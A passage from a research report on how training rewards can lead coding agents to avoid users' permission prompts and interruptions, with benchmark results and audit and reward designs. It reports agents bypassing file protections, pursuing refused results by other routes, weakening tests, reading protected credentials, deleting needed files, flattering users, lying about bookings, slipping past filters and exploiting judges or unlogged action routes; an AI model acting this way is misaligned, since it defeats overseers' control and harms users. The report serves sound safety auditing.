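| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | About half as many |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had only typed gibberish. Han and colleagues recommend choosing a lower weight, and saw no such repetition at 0.1. But the follow-up questions had already halved at that weight, which a check for strange goodbyes alone would have missed.

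The questions the model stopped asking were ones like "How can I help you further?", so users may not have missed them. Still, the result shows that a reward for popular responses can make a model ask less, even without an explicit penalty for questions. The cause was a positive reward for ending the conversation, which the rule about unscored options doesn't cover.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI thinks that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the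 ratings.

The update passed most of OpenAI's tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. A/B tests of coding agents could mislead in a similar way, since users might prefer an agent that asks for fewer approvals until an action it took without asking causes damage.

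### Agents that pay for their questions

Several groups have penalized models for asking questions during training. Sun and colleagues ran the most informative experiment for coding. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the functions in a program that a fix would have to change. One language model rewrote the task descriptions to make them vague, and a second model played a user who knew the original description.

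The reward for completing the task came with a price list for questions:

| Question | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| The user can answer from the original description | None, with a bonus of 0.05 per session if all questions are of this kind |
| The user thinks about it but doesn't know | −0.1 |
| The user would have to inspect code or do other extra work | −0.5 |

A separate term rewarded the agent for following the user's preferences, some of which concerned how many questions to ask and when.

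Despite the penalty, training raised the share of vague tasks on which the agent asked at least one question from 50% to 100%. The agent still rarely asked when the description was precise. During training, the average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 1.2 per session, and most of the added questions were ones the user could easily answer. Questions the user could not answer became more common at first, then rarer. When the group removed the penalty, the agent asked more and more burdensome questions.

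The agent asked more questions because it needed the missing information to complete the task and good questions were not penalized. Permission requests are different because approval adds nothing to the agent's score in a typical coding benchmark, where the tests give the same result whether or not anyone approved the command. If a trainer penalized permission requests, the agent would gain nothing from asking to offset the penalty. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a penalty on denials would be equally harmless.

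The training formula also limits the penalty for bad questions by keeping each attempt's total reward between 0 and 1. An attempt that scores 0 on the task loses nothing more for asking them. When the agent is likely to fail completely, even the most burdensome question therefore carries effectively no penalty.

Sun and colleagues also found that an agent became worse at following a user preference when the reward left it out. Some simulated users wanted the agent to write in JSON, a structured text format. In a version trained without the preference term, the score for following this preference fell from about 1.0 to 0.3, even though the reward did not penalize JSON. An agent could similarly become worse at following an instruction such as "ask before you install anything" if the trainer rewards only finished work.

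The group then tested the trained agent with 33 people who had programming experience, in 300 sessions across three models. The agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the untrained model and GPT-5. Participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of cases, and gave the agent an overall score of 3.75, close to GPT-5's 3.79 and above the untrained model's 3.45. But the agent also asked more questions that took real effort to answer, which had stayed rare with simulated users. A penalty based on a simulator's estimate of effort can therefore miss some of the effort that questions require from people.

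In other designs, the penalty for asking depends on the number of questions. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) trained robot-controlling agents that could ask a set number of questions without penalty and were penalized for each one above that limit. With a higher limit, the agents completed more tasks but also asked more questions relative to the minimum they needed. A trainer can use the limit to balance task success against interruptions of the user.

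*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) describes a reward that shrinks with every step of the conversation, which discourages the agent from asking questions indefinitely. If each question multiplied the final reward by 0.9, a question would have to raise the expected reward by more than 11% to make up for the reduction. The navigation benchmark in *Ask When It Pays* (2026) similarly lowers an agent's score for every question, but it gives every failed attempt zero, so, as in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, an agent that would fail anyway loses nothing by asking.

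A trainer can also target bad questions specifically. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains an agent to clarify a research request before starting the research, penalises questions that repeat earlier ones or stray from the topic. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead adds a reward for informative questions, based on how much each question raises the probability of the correct answer. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, the log-likelihood ratio is log(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.1. These probabilities come from a separate model that stays fixed during training, so that the reward doesn't drift as the agent learns. This measure suits questions that seek missing information, but it would give little reward for asking permission to run `pip install`, because a "yes" doesn't make the agent's solution more correct.

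### The nearest evidence on refusals

None of these cases isolates a penalty on denied permission requests or on interruptions of a coding agent. The robotics experiments described earlier come closer, because their only negative reward came from interventions by a human or simulated supervisor. Among coding products, Cursor Tab is the closest, because Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain designed its reward to discourage suggestions that developers reject. The new model made fewer suggestions, as they intended. But unlike a completion model, which leaves the developer to write the code when it makes no suggestion, a coding agent can still run a command without asking permission.

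Even for completions, the effect depends on how the trainer counts refusals. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later added other targets because maximising that rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. A coding agent scored on its approval rate would have a similar incentive to request many trivial approvals, which is the opposite of bundling.

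| Case | What could lower the reward | What changed | Real users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer's tool calls (Jackson and colleagues) | Failed attempts, unless they contained a broken tool call | More deliberately broken calls on hard tasks | Yes |
| Composer's edits (Jackson and colleagues) | Bad edits, but not questions | More questions and fewer edits | Yes |
| Cursor Tab (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) | Rejected suggestions | 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher accept rate | Yes |
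| Meta AI (Han and colleagues) | Responses unlikely to receive a heart | Up to 28% more hearts, more goodbyes and about half as many follow-up questions | Yes |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Thumbs-down ratings, among other signals | More sycophancy, possibly for several reasons | Yes |
| Simulated chatbot users (Williams and colleagues) | Bad ratings | Lies about bookings and harmful advice to susceptible users | No |
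| AppWorld (Chen and colleagues) | Failed tests of the task | About six times less batching of code | No |
| Vague coding tasks (Sun and colleagues) | Failed tasks, burdensome questions and ignored preferences | Questions on 100% of vague tasks, up from 50% | Only in a test after training |
| Robot control (*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*) | Questions above a set limit | More questions and more success with a higher limit | No, a language model generated the rewards |

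## How to test whether training has made an agent avoid its user's control

Denials and interruptions may fall after training because the agent proposes better actions or because it avoids permission prompts. To find out which, an auditor can compare *checkpoints* (saved versions of the model) from before and after training by running both on the same tasks with a scripted user instead of a real one.

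### Why fewer interventions prove nothing alone

Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, its employees' interventions in Claude Code fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself judged how hard each task was and whether it had succeeded.

These figures fit a more skilled agent, but they also fit users who trust it more, or an agent that gives them fewer chances to intervene. Suppose that users intervene only against actions they object to, and that a session originally contained nine of these. The same fall can then come about in two very different ways:

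| | Actions the user would object to | Share the user stops or refuses | Interventions | Unwanted actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 | 60% | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| After, with more skill | 5.5 | 60% | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| After, with more trust or fewer chances | 9 | 37% | 3.3 | 5.7 |

The doubled success rate is evidence of greater skill, but it covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure averages all sessions. An agent can also finish more tasks because it no longer waits for approval.

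A scripted user separates these explanations because its reactions follow fixed rules and can't change as trust grows. If employees had only come to trust Claude more, the old and new checkpoints would behave alike in the test. A more skilled checkpoint would propose fewer objectionable actions but would still ask before the same share of actions that need permission. If the new checkpoint asks before a smaller share, it is giving the user fewer chances to refuse.

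To measure trust, the company needs real users. It can keep a randomly chosen group on the old version without telling them. If interventions also fall in that group, the users or their tasks must have changed, because the model is the same.

### Tasks, checkpoints and a scripted user

Each test task needs a project, a request, and a list of gated actions that the auditor draws up in advance. In the billing example, the request would be to repair the failing tests, and the gated action would be to install a new library. The agent must be able to take the gated action without approval, or the test can't detect whether it acts without asking. The test therefore has to run in an isolated copy of the project, where such an action does no harm.

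The task must also give a careful agent a way to succeed. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, checked this by running three scripted agents through every scenario. They kept a scenario only if the cautious agent crossed fewer of the marked boundaries than the overeager one and the task was solvable without crossing any. For tasks in which the agent has to ask a person something, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) requires that models solve at most 5% of the tasks without asking, and that at least one model solve close to 90% when given all the person's answers. A test of permission requests should mix tasks that require a gated action, tasks where one is tempting but unnecessary, and tasks that contain none. The last group shows whether a checkpoint asks for permission needlessly.

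Both checkpoints need the same harness, tools and instructions, because the harness can matter more than the model. Qu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 in several coding products. It took out-of-scope actions in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, whose design makes the agent ask before it continues, and in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code. An auditor who tested the old checkpoint in last year's harness and the new one in this year's could mistake the effect of a harness change for an effect of training.

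Two checkpoints that start the same task soon reach different states, and *Reach or Solve?* (2026) points out that ordinary evaluations score them from those different states. For example, one checkpoint may never reach the point where a library looks useful. The auditor can remove this difference by starting both from a recorded state just before the decision. *SEAM* (2026) did this for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and rebuilt the exact state before the agent submitted a form. In one version the agent continued, and in the other it first had to answer whether to submit or stop. Adding the question reduced harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points. A test should therefore never ask the agent whether it needs permission, since this can change the behaviour under study.

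Runs from a recorded state show only which action the agent chooses at that point. Runs of the whole task are also needed to detect whether the agent had earlier steered towards situations with weaker oversight.

The auditor then varies the user's behaviour at random:

- **Denials.** In half of the runs the scripted user refuses the first request for a gated action, and in the other half approves it. The agent can't know the answer before it asks, so the two halves should show the same asking rate up to that point. If they differ by more than chance, something is wrong with the test.
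- **Interruptions.** In half of the runs the instructions say that the user is watching and may stop the work, and in the other half that nobody can stop it until the end. Someone answers permission requests in both halves, so that only the possibility of an interruption differs.

The script should interrupt more often than real users do, because at their usual rate most runs would contain no interruption at all.

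Real people would make poor test users because their answers vary too much. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of respondents said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. If they tested the new checkpoint on a careless day, its requests would look better than they were.

The wording of a refusal has to stay constant too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) says that a bare "denied" encourages retries and workarounds, and that a harness should tell the model who refused. It leaves open whether models retry a refused action in another form. The refusal should also state whether it covers one library or all work on dates, so the auditor can tell whether the agent obeyed.

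### What to count

| Measure | How to count it | Change that suggests avoidance | Harmless reason for the same change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per gated action | Gated actions the agent asked about, divided by all those it asked about or carried out | Fall | The agent no longer needs the actions it used to ask about |
| Unasked actions | Gated actions carried out without approval, per task | Rise | The agent gets further into the task |
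| Actions per request | Separate actions that one request covers | Rise | The agent groups steps that belong together and lists them clearly |
| Time to the first irreversible step | Steps and seconds before an action that the user can't easily undo | Fall, above all when the user can interrupt | The model has become faster |
| Behaviour after a denial | Share of denials after which the agent pursues the refused result in another way | Rise | The agent misunderstood what the user refused |

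The first two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the old checkpoint attempts 50 gated actions in 100 tasks, asking permission for 40 and carrying out 10 without asking. The new checkpoint finds better solutions and attempts only 20, asking permission for 12. The asking rate has fallen from 80% to 60%, but the number of actions taken without asking has also fallen, from 10 to 8. Users are slightly safer, although the agent is less inclined to ask.

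The auditor should measure the time to an irreversible step in seconds, because that is how long the user has to react, and also in steps, because the step count doesn't depend on the model's speed. If a run contains no irreversible step, the auditor should count it as having lasted until the end without one. Leaving such runs out would make a checkpoint that rarely takes irreversible steps look as quick to take them as one that always does.

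After a denial, an agent can report that it is blocked, ask what the user would prefer, continue with a different and permitted plan, repeat the request, or pursue the refused result another way. Only the last defeats the denial. The number of repeated attempts depends on the type of restriction. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents under a strict security policy, and 675 of 2,051 runs hit at least one refusal. Runs that met the limit on network access averaged 10.5 refusals, compared with 1.4 for runs that lacked a system privilege. A checkpoint would therefore appear more persistent if its tasks involved more network access, so the auditor should count how many separate objections the agent ignored and compare checkpoints on the same type of restriction.

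The counts should come from recorded actions and files, not from the agent's own account. *The Troy Moment* (2026), which tests what agents do when a task becomes impossible within its limits, identifies violations from tool events and changes to protected files. A log of shell commands isn't enough, because agents also edit files through built-in tools that don't use the shell. Qu and colleagues therefore combined the command log with each product's event log and compared the files before and after every run.

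Developers already make similar comparisons for other habits. *LEGO-RL* (2026) scanned 420 agent runs from the start of training and 420 from the end. The share of runs in which the agent reread a file it had edited rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, and broken tool calls fell from 1.07% to 0.15% of all calls. The table omits permission requests, but the same scan could count them if the tasks included actions that require permission.

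### How many gated actions a test needs

Suppose the old checkpoint asks before 20% of gated actions, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a fall to 17%. For two independent groups, the number of gated actions needed from each checkpoint is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big(p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.160 + 0.141)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}600$$

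where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two asking rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting a fall of this size if it exists. With one gated action per run, this means 2,600 runs for each checkpoint.

Actions from one session usually resemble each other, since an agent that has asked once is more likely to ask again. Treating repeated samples as independent makes the result look more certain than it is, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for the correlation. If every session contains $m$ gated actions and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the required number of actions is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With five actions per session and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and the auditor needs about 4,700 gated actions from 940 sessions.

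Repeated runs of one task also aren't independent evidence. Running 100 tasks 26 times each gives 2,600 gated actions, but far less information than 2,600 different tasks would. *CodeMidas* (2026), which compares coding agents early and late in training, accounts for this by resampling whole tasks to compute its error margins.

Using the same tasks for both checkpoints reduces the required sample size again, because if one checkpoint makes few requests on a task, the other usually will too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses such pairs in its sample-size formula. If the two checkpoints' decisions on matching actions have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,300 pairs are enough to detect the fall from 20% to 17%.

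Two parts of the design increase the sample the test needs. First, an auditor who checks five measures has five chances of a false alarm. Under Holm's correction, which *evalci* applies to multiple comparisons, the smallest of the five p-values has to be below 1% instead of 5%. For the asking rate, this raises the required sample from 2,600 to about 3,900. Second, the auditor will want to know whether the new checkpoint changes its behaviour more than the old one does when the user can interrupt. Detecting a difference of three percentage points between those two changes takes about four times as many gated actions as the simple comparison.

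A test can miss actions that are rare but serious. If a checkpoint takes no unrequested action in 100 opportunities, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. To lower this limit to 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 opportunities with no such action.

### ImpasseBench: what agents do when something blocks them

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, ImpasseBench, by adding faults such as a denied file permission or a missing dependency to 102 solvable repair tasks. Of the twelve kinds of fault, some need outside help, some only prevent the agent from testing its repair, and others disappear when the agent tries again. In one control condition, the reported bug is already absent. The group collected 19,371 runs from eight models, with a limit of 80 steps per run.

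Each agent was judged by the evidence it had already seen. For a denied write, the evidence is sufficient once the agent has also found out who owns the file or has failed to change the file's permissions. When only outside help could fix the fault, agents had sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued until the limit.

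Each run also had a counterpart in which the agent had an extra tool for handing the problem to a person and instructions on when to use it.

| After sufficient evidence of a fault that needs outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that reach the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included attempts to read protected credentials and changes that weakened the tests. Before the tool was available, these requests appeared in 18.0% of such runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash but in no more than about 4% with any other model. The tool also led to some needless handoffs. In ten runs, the agent gave up without repairing a fault that would have cleared after another attempt.

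Tianyu Chen and colleagues also tested a harness that reminds the agent of the evidence it has collected. Without any training, a model that had rarely used the handoff tool went from using it in 16.3% of blocked runs to 42.5%. So when a checkpoint appears to have learned to respect refusals, the cause may be a better tool or reminder rather than training.

ImpasseBench is a good model for measuring behaviour after a denial, but its denials come from the operating system. A file may be protected from changes deliberately or by mistake, so an agent that tries to restore access could believe it is repairing a fault. A user's refusal is clearly intentional, and agents may respond to it differently.

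### "Overeager Coding Agents": what agents do without asking

Qu and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which nothing blocks the agent and it has to work out the limits of its task. In one scenario, the user asks it to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some production credentials. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. An agent that deletes the credentials completes the request but causes serious damage.

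The benchmark contains 500 scenarios, with about 7,500 runs across four coding products and six models. A run counts as overeager if the agent crosses at least one marked boundary. In OpenHands, between 0.2% and 4.5% of runs were overeager. In the other products, the three models that ran in all four were overeager in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs.

The most widely quoted result comes from a smaller set of 76 scenarios. Each had two versions that differed only in whether the prompt contained a block of text headed "Scope of consent". All of these runs used Claude Code as the harness:

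| Model | Overeager runs with the block | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

So the rise from 0% to 17.1% occurred in GLM-4.6, another company's model running in Anthropic's harness. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper limit. When they also randomly varied the prompt's wording, the number of files and other features, the effect shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points.

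An auditor should run each task both with and without a written rule. The test measures whether the agent obeys the rule when one is given, and whether it recognises that it should ask when there is no rule. If training has weakened only this recognition, a test that always states the rule could miss the change.

The automatic scoring also needs checking. On a sample of 50 runs, it found every violation that a human found, but about a quarter of its alarms were false, all in one category of scenario. The benchmark switches permission prompts off, so it counts actions that go too far but can't measure how often an agent would have used a prompt.

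### Tests that continue real sessions

An agent may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) therefore began each test with part of a real coding session. It cut off 100 SWE-chat sessions at a suitable point, and a language model then played the user and produced the tool results for up to three more exchanges.

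The 900 test runs covered three models in three situations. A judge model compared test transcripts with real ones and picked the test as more realistic in 42% of comparisons. It picked the unaltered source sessions in 43% and scenarios invented from scratch in only 29%. No model said that it was in a test, and only five of the 900 runs contained a remark that might have hinted at it.

The models' behavior depended mostly on the situation. When the user asked only questions, the models changed files anyway in 6% to 31% of runs. When a file they needed was protected, they got around the protection in 87% to 94% of runs. Lim and Neo then added a written project rule against bypassing the protection. Two of the models stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 runs. Those 13 violations are much stronger evidence of disregard for the user's limits than the original 87% to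 94%, because without the rule the models might have mistaken the protection for a fault.

A company could run old and new checkpoints from these same cuts. It would have to check that the agent reaches a point where it could overstep, because in some of the tests it never did. The existing results also depend on one small model, which played the user, supplied the tool results and judged the outcome.

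*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) is a benchmark that interrupts web agents mid-task to add, revise or withdraw a request, and measures how well six models adapt. An agent could score well on it and still rush through irreversible steps before an interruption arrives.

### Violations in 20,574 real sessions

Tests can't show how often a problem occurs in daily work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues looked for breakdowns in 20,574 logged sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. A language model found 16,118 episodes in which a developer had visibly corrected or rejected something. In 38.33% of these episodes, the agent had violated an explicit constraint. This percentage doesn't measure how often agents violate constraints across all sessions or actions.

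Constraint violations made up 49.49% of breakdowns for agents in a terminal and 32.26% for agents in a code editor. But terminal agents had fewer breakdowns overall, at 0.051 per user message compared with 0.132. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 2.5 constraint violations per 100 user messages in the terminal and 4.3 in the editor, so terminal agents probably violate constraints less often.

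Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns became rarer, but constraint violations made up a growing share of them. Violations may still have become less frequent overall. For example, if breakdowns per message fell by half while the share that were violations rose from 30% to 45%, violations per message would fall by a quarter.

Many of these violations don't involve permission. Some agents ignored a limit on how much code to write, and others kept asking for confirmation after the user had told them not to. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, but in most of those the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation.

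Tang and colleagues count only the actions that developers complained about. Their count misses unrequested actions that nobody noticed and those that developers reversed without complaining. If training taught an agent to act where users don't look, the count could fall, which would look like an improvement.

### Tracing a change to its cause

These tests measure how agents behave but do not show which training produced the behaviour. Tianyu Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence they found to training that rewards finished tasks. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards may favour correct code over obedience to constraints. Neither group trained a model to test its explanation.

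Comparing checkpoints from before and after training can help show whether training changed the agent's behavior, but training usually changes several things at once. The later checkpoint may have been trained on new tasks and with a reward for speed as well as a penalty for denials. To isolate the penalty's effect, a company has to train two versions from the same starting checkpoint, with the same tasks and settings, and let denials and interruptions lower the reward in only one of them.

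The test should include several training runs for each version of the agent, because two runs with identical settings can produce different models. With only one run per version, the auditor can't tell an effect of the penalty from ordinary variation between runs, even if they measure each checkpoint precisely over thousands of gated actions.

The actions that require permission should also differ in how often users refuse them, because the agent has more incentive to skip the prompt when a refusal is more likely. If the penalty teaches avoidance, the rate at which the agent asks should fall more for adding new libraries than for running tests, which users refuse less often. A similar fall for both would suggest a general reluctance to ask.

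The version trained without the penalty may also request permission less often than the starting checkpoint, because the penalty is only part of the incentive to skip prompts. Suppose the starting checkpoint requests permission before 20% of gated actions, the version trained without the penalty before 18%, and the version trained with it before 15%. Comparing the last version only with the starting checkpoint would attribute the whole drop of five percentage points to the penalty, when it accounts for three.

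## How to learn from these events without rewarding avoidance

A trainer who finds that an agent has learned to avoid permission prompts can change what the reward counts. In the asking model, where users deny 7% of requests and stop 3% of actions taken without asking, the agent earns an average of 0.86 when it asks and 0.94 when it doesn't. The table shows how this gap depends on the rules for denials and interruptions. The trainer can also deduct a *charge* for every action the agent takes without asking, and the last column gives the charge above which asking earns more.

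| Rule | Asking | Not asking | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials and interruptions both cost 1 | 0.86 | 0.94 | Above 0.08 |
| Only interruptions cost 1 | 0.93 | 0.94 | Above 0.01 |
| Neither costs anything | 0.93 | 0.97 | Above 0.04 |
| Only interruptions cost 1, and a justified request earns 1 even if the user denies it | 1.00 | 0.94 | None |

Removing the penalties for both denials and interruptions leaves a larger gap than removing only the penalty for denials, because the interruption penalty also applies to actions the agent takes without asking. A trainer who wants to drop most interruptions from the reward should therefore keep those that stop an action that required permission when the agent hadn't asked for it.

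### Leaving the events out of training

The simplest change is to discard every session in which the user denied a request or interrupted the agent. This removes the penalty but leaves a small incentive to avoid the permission prompt. Suppose each remaining session receives a reward of 1 and the average reward over all tasks is 0.5, so each remaining session reinforces the agent's choice by 0.5. The trainer keeps 93% of the sessions in which the agent asked and 97% of those in which it didn't. Averaged over all sessions, including the discarded ones, the reinforcement is then 0.465 for asking and 0.485 for not asking. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

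*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) explains why switching off learning while a robot is interrupted doesn't help. The robot still collects less reward in that trial. By exploring, it can discover that trials last longer when it locks a certain door, without ever learning that an off switch is behind it.

Removal does work in one theoretical case. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that when several agents learn side by side and can detect interruptions, removing the interrupted observations can keep the interruptions from affecting what they learn. These agents estimate the value of each action from single steps, so deleting one step doesn't alter the others. But a policy gradient often gives every step the reward of the whole session, so if a denial kept the agent from finishing, deleting the denied step leaves the lower reward on all the others.

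Discarding sessions also loses information about bad actions. If every user refused a command, the agent would never be penalized for it, because training would treat the command as exactly average. On hard tasks, an average score is better than what an honest attempt would earn, which is how Composer learned to exploit its discarded examples.

### Removing the penalty for a denied request

A trainer can instead keep the session and set the reward for a denial to 0. The agent still has a reason to make better proposals, because a refused action completes no work. If users refuse `pip install pendulum` half the time, proposing it earns at most 0.5 on average, while a repair that nobody refuses earns 1.

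This change takes little work, but the trainer has to find every place where a denial lowers the reward. A judge that scores tool results may count the rejection message as an error, and a classifier that detects user dissatisfaction may flag the explanation that follows.

If requests carry no penalty, the agent can also learn to repeat them until the user approves. If users refuse a command half of the time and decide independently each time, an agent that asks up to three times gets approval in 87.5% of cases. The trainer can prevent this by penalising the agent for trying again to get a refused result, whether by the same command or a different one, but not for the first request.

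### Crediting a justified request

Even without the penalty, asking earns slightly less than not asking because work the user denies earns nothing. The trainer can correct this by giving a justified request the full reward of 1 whether the user approves or denies it. Asking then earns more than not asking (1 versus 0.94) without any penalty.

The trainer can use part of this margin to discourage needless questions by applying a small penalty to every prompt. As long as the penalty is below 0.06, asking remains better for gated actions. For a harmless test run that nobody would deny or stop, acting directly earns 1 and asking earns 1 minus the penalty, so the agent does better to run the tests without asking.

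Asking has an advantage only because users stop some of the actions the agent takes without asking. If $u$ is the share they stop, not asking earns $1 - 2u$, so the penalty per prompt must stay below $2u$ for asking to earn more. If users watch less closely and stop only 1% of these actions, the limit falls from 0.06 to 0.02. If nobody watches, not asking earns 1, the same as asking before the penalty, so any penalty makes asking the worse choice.

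The credit also removes the agent's reason to prefer proposals that users accept. In the billing example, a request for the library would earn as much as the rounding fix, unless the trainer withholds the credit. A request should therefore count as justified only if the action is gated and was sensible given what the agent could have known. The request for `pendulum` fails this test if the project's documentation forbids new libraries, but it may pass if only the developer knew the rule.

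#### The judge

With thousands of sessions, a language model would probably have to judge which requests were justified. Random mistakes would do little harm. If the judge correctly labels a share $j$ of the justified requests that users denied, asking earns $0.93 + 0.07j$, which exceeds 0.94 once $j$ is above one seventh.

Mistakes the agent can cause are more serious. An agent could learn which explanations convince the judge and earn credit for unnecessary actions. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained similarly learned to get past the model that filtered out its harmful conversations.

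If the judge saw only the task, the project's rules, the relevant files and the proposed command, the agent couldn't sway the judge with its explanation. The trainer can also have people or a different model judge a sample of requests, without using their verdicts as reward. If the training judge credits more and more requests while the verdicts on the sample stay the same, the agent has probably learned to exploit the training judge.

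#### Tired users

Rewarding an agent for requesting permission can make it ask so often that users stop reading the requests carefully, as the testers in Anthropic's study did over a long session. Some users switch the prompts off, which lets the agent act without asking. Anthropic says that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto towards bypassing the checks entirely, until the company adopted auto mode.

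In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic advises against requiring people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anything safer. It recommends judging oversight by whether people can monitor the agent and step in when it matters. This supports rewarding an agent's permission requests only when they come before actions that require approval, and giving other requests some penalty.

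#### What developers say they train for

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same with their models. It says a model's ability to recognise and act on its own uncertainty complements permission systems and human oversight. It cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, but it doesn't publish the reward or say how it handles questions the user didn't want.

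The reasons Claude Code stops on its own suggest how much such training covers:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before an action | 11% |

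In most of these cases, the agent needs something from the user to do the task well, so rewarding finished work already encourages it to ask. Approval is different because an agent can be certain that `pendulum` would solve the date problem and still lack permission to install it. Training it to notice uncertainty wouldn't necessarily make it ask. Cursor's stated aim for Composer also concerns ambiguity, since Jackson and colleagues want the model to ask when a prompt is unclear. Neither company has said that it rewards requests for permission.

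### Charging for unasked actions

To penalize an agent for taking gated actions without asking, the trainer needs a record of those actions, and the harness's permission log isn't enough. In the billing example, `python -m pip install pendulum` matches an allow rule, so the log lists it as a permitted command. The trainer has to define gated actions by their effects and look for those effects. For a library, the harness could compare the installed packages before and after each command, then check whether the user had approved the change. Detecting other gated actions would require a record of files changed outside the project, network destinations, and changes to shared branches.

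This is manageable in a test project, where the trainer writes the list. It is harder in customers' repositories, because an action that one team gates can be routine for another, and the written rules are often incomplete. A detailed record of effects also contains more private data than a log of approvals.

If the log misses a random share of the actions an agent takes without asking, a larger penalty for not asking can compensate. The penalty multiplied by the share of these actions recorded must exceed the reward advantage of not asking. If the log misses half of them, the minimum penalty doubles, from 0.08 to 0.16 with the denial penalty and from 0.01 to 0.02 without it.

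A classifier could help find actions the user didn't ask for. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test set, which would raise the required charge only from 0.08 to about 0.096. Backslash Security, a security company, calls the classifier almost certainly better than the human reviewer it replaces, but considers that a low standard. A classifier used for training needs to meet a higher standard, because training would reinforce any unrequested actions it misses.

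A larger charge doesn't help if the agent can tell which actions the record misses. Suppose the harness always records installations from the shell and never those from a script. With the denial penalty and a charge of 0.16, a shell installation without approval earns 0.78, a request earns 0.86 and an installation from a script earns 0.94. Training then favours installing from a script, however high the charge.

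Leike and colleagues built a small test of this problem. An agent can take a shortcut to its goal across a marked cell, but it loses points for doing so only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see when. The agent should behave the same way in both cases, but the reward gives it no incentive to. Neither of the two learning methods they tested did well on the group of problems that includes this one.

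Credit for justified requests is more robust here because it raises the reward for asking to 1, above the 0.94 for installing from a script. If users never stop installations from scripts, those also earn 1 and asking loses its advantage. The trainer then has to improve the record.

The charge and the cost per prompt together determine how sure an agent has to be before it acts alone. Let $g$ be the probability that an action is gated, $k$ the cost per prompt and $h$ the charge. With full credit for justified requests, asking earns $1-k$, while not asking earns $1 - g(0.06 + h)$ on average. The agent should ask if

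$$g > \frac{k}{0.06 + h}$$

With a cost of 0.03 and no charge, this means the agent asks when the probability that the action is gated is above 50%. A charge of 0.1 lowers that threshold to 19%, and a charge of 1 lowers it to about 3%. A trainer who sets a very high charge to be safe will get an agent that asks about almost everything.

### Scoring the action by later review

The changes described so far still depend on how users react. A reviewer could instead score the proposed action itself, whether the user approved it, denied it or never saw it. Penalizing denials rewards dangerous commands that users approve, and the reviewer would also catch those.

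Anthropic has done something like this to evaluate auto mode, though it doesn't say that it trains on the results. A model gave flagged sessions two scores from 0 to 10, one for harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, 0 is a reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is damage to a production system, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking its entire source code.

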